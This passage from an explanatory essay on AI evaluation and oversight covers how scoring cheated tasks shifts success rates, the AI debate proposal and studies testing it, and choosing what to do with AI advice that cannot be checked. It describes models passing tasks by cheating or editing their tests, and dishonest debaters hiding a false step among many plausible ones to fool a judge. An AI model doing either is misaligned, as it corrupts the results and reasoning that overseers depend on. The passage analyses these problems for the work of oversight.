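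Suppose, for example, that a model attempts 100 tasks. It completes 50 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30.

| Treatment of the 20 cheated tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Leave them out | 50 of 80, or 62.5% |
| Count them as failures | 50 of 100, or 50% |

The time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, can change even more than the success rate. If success falls by ten percentage points each time the tasks double in length, a 20-point difference in scoring can quadruple the horizon, from five hours to twenty.

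Which score to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to give the model a job should count cheating as failure, because the job will not get done. Someone who wants to know what the model can do may learn little from either extreme, since it might have completed some of the 20 tasks without cheating if it had tried. A user who sees only a headline figure of 70% doesn't know that the score depends on how cheating was counted.

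Cheating also makes the 3/n rule unreliable. If the model edits its tests whenever it gets stuck, dozens of 300 recorded passes may actually be failures. Testers can reduce this risk by reading a sample of the attempts in full, or by keeping some tests where the model cannot reach them.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that people could judge questions beyond their own abilities by having two AI systems argue about them. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether a 400-page contract lets her sublet a flat. One system says it does, and quotes clause 12. The other replies that clause 31 overrides clause 12 in her case. She now has to read only those two clauses instead of all 400 pages.

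The proposal assumes that lying is harder than exposing a lie. A dishonest debater has to defend every step of a false argument, while an honest one needs to find only one bad step that the judge can recognise. Irving and colleagues showed that, in an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge can settle a class of problems that theorists believe is much larger than the class whose solutions are easy to check, which includes factoring.

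*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested how well debate works when the debaters and judges are imperfect. AI models that could read a short story debated the answers to questions about it, while the judges saw only their arguments and some verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without a debate. These baselines were low because judges without a debate had nothing to read, so the experiment shows that debate can pass on information honestly, but not that it is better than reading the story.

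Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than having one AI argue for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

Later results have also been mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studied overseers much weaker than the systems they oversee, measuring the gap in Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player would be expected to score about 91% in chess, it estimated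 that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game. That was much better than in the other three games it tested, but still too low to rely on when lives are at stake.

In theory, a dishonest debater can also break a false claim into a hundred plausible steps, at least one of which must be wrong, without either side being able to find out which. The honest debater then knows that the argument fails but can't show the judge where. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules under which an honest debater can still win with about as much computation as its opponent. Their proof assumes that the argument doesn't depend too heavily on small changes in how likely each step is, which may not be true of real arguments.

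Debate is also of little use if both systems have learned the same mistake, since neither will challenge a step that both rate as correct. The twelve rounds of checks on the Manin proof suggest that this is a practical worry.

### When there is no cheap check

Suppose a coastal city asks an AI system how to prepare for sea levels in 2080, and the system recommends moving 20,000 people inland instead of building a sea wall. Officials can check the arithmetic and the height of the ground. A debate might turn up a flood map that the recommendation didn't account for. But nobody can formally define a good outcome or look up the right answer.

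The city can't rely on a track record either. If it asked for one fifty-year forecast a year, it would have to wait about 350 years for 300 results, and the forecasts would overlap too much to be independent. A good record on next year's tides would be little evidence that the system can predict whether people will still want to live by the sea in 2080. Even in 2080, officials will not see what would have happened if they had built the wall. They also can't use the earlier break-even calculation to work out whether their own corrections would improve the advice, because they don't know how accurate the system is.

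The city could limit the stakes, for example by buying the 200 lowest houses from owners who want to leave and deciding about the rest later. This would make the loss much smaller if the advice is wrong, but the delay would leave the remaining residents at risk for longer if it is right.

It can also prefer steps that it can undo. If the city keeps the land for the wall free of buildings, it can still build the wall in ten years, but it could hardly restore a neighbourhood after demolishing it and scattering its residents. An action is reversible in practice only if someone is watching for signs of failure and has the authority to change course. Robodebt, for example, lasted four years, although the Australian government could have stopped it at any time.

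Or the city can decide as it would have without the AI. Doing the opposite of what the system recommends would still make the decision depend on the AI. Officials can still use the parts they have checked, such as the flood map. They may be giving up advice that was better than their own judgment, and they have no way of knowing. They still have to decide about the wall, and their own engineers can't know what conditions will be like in 2080 either.
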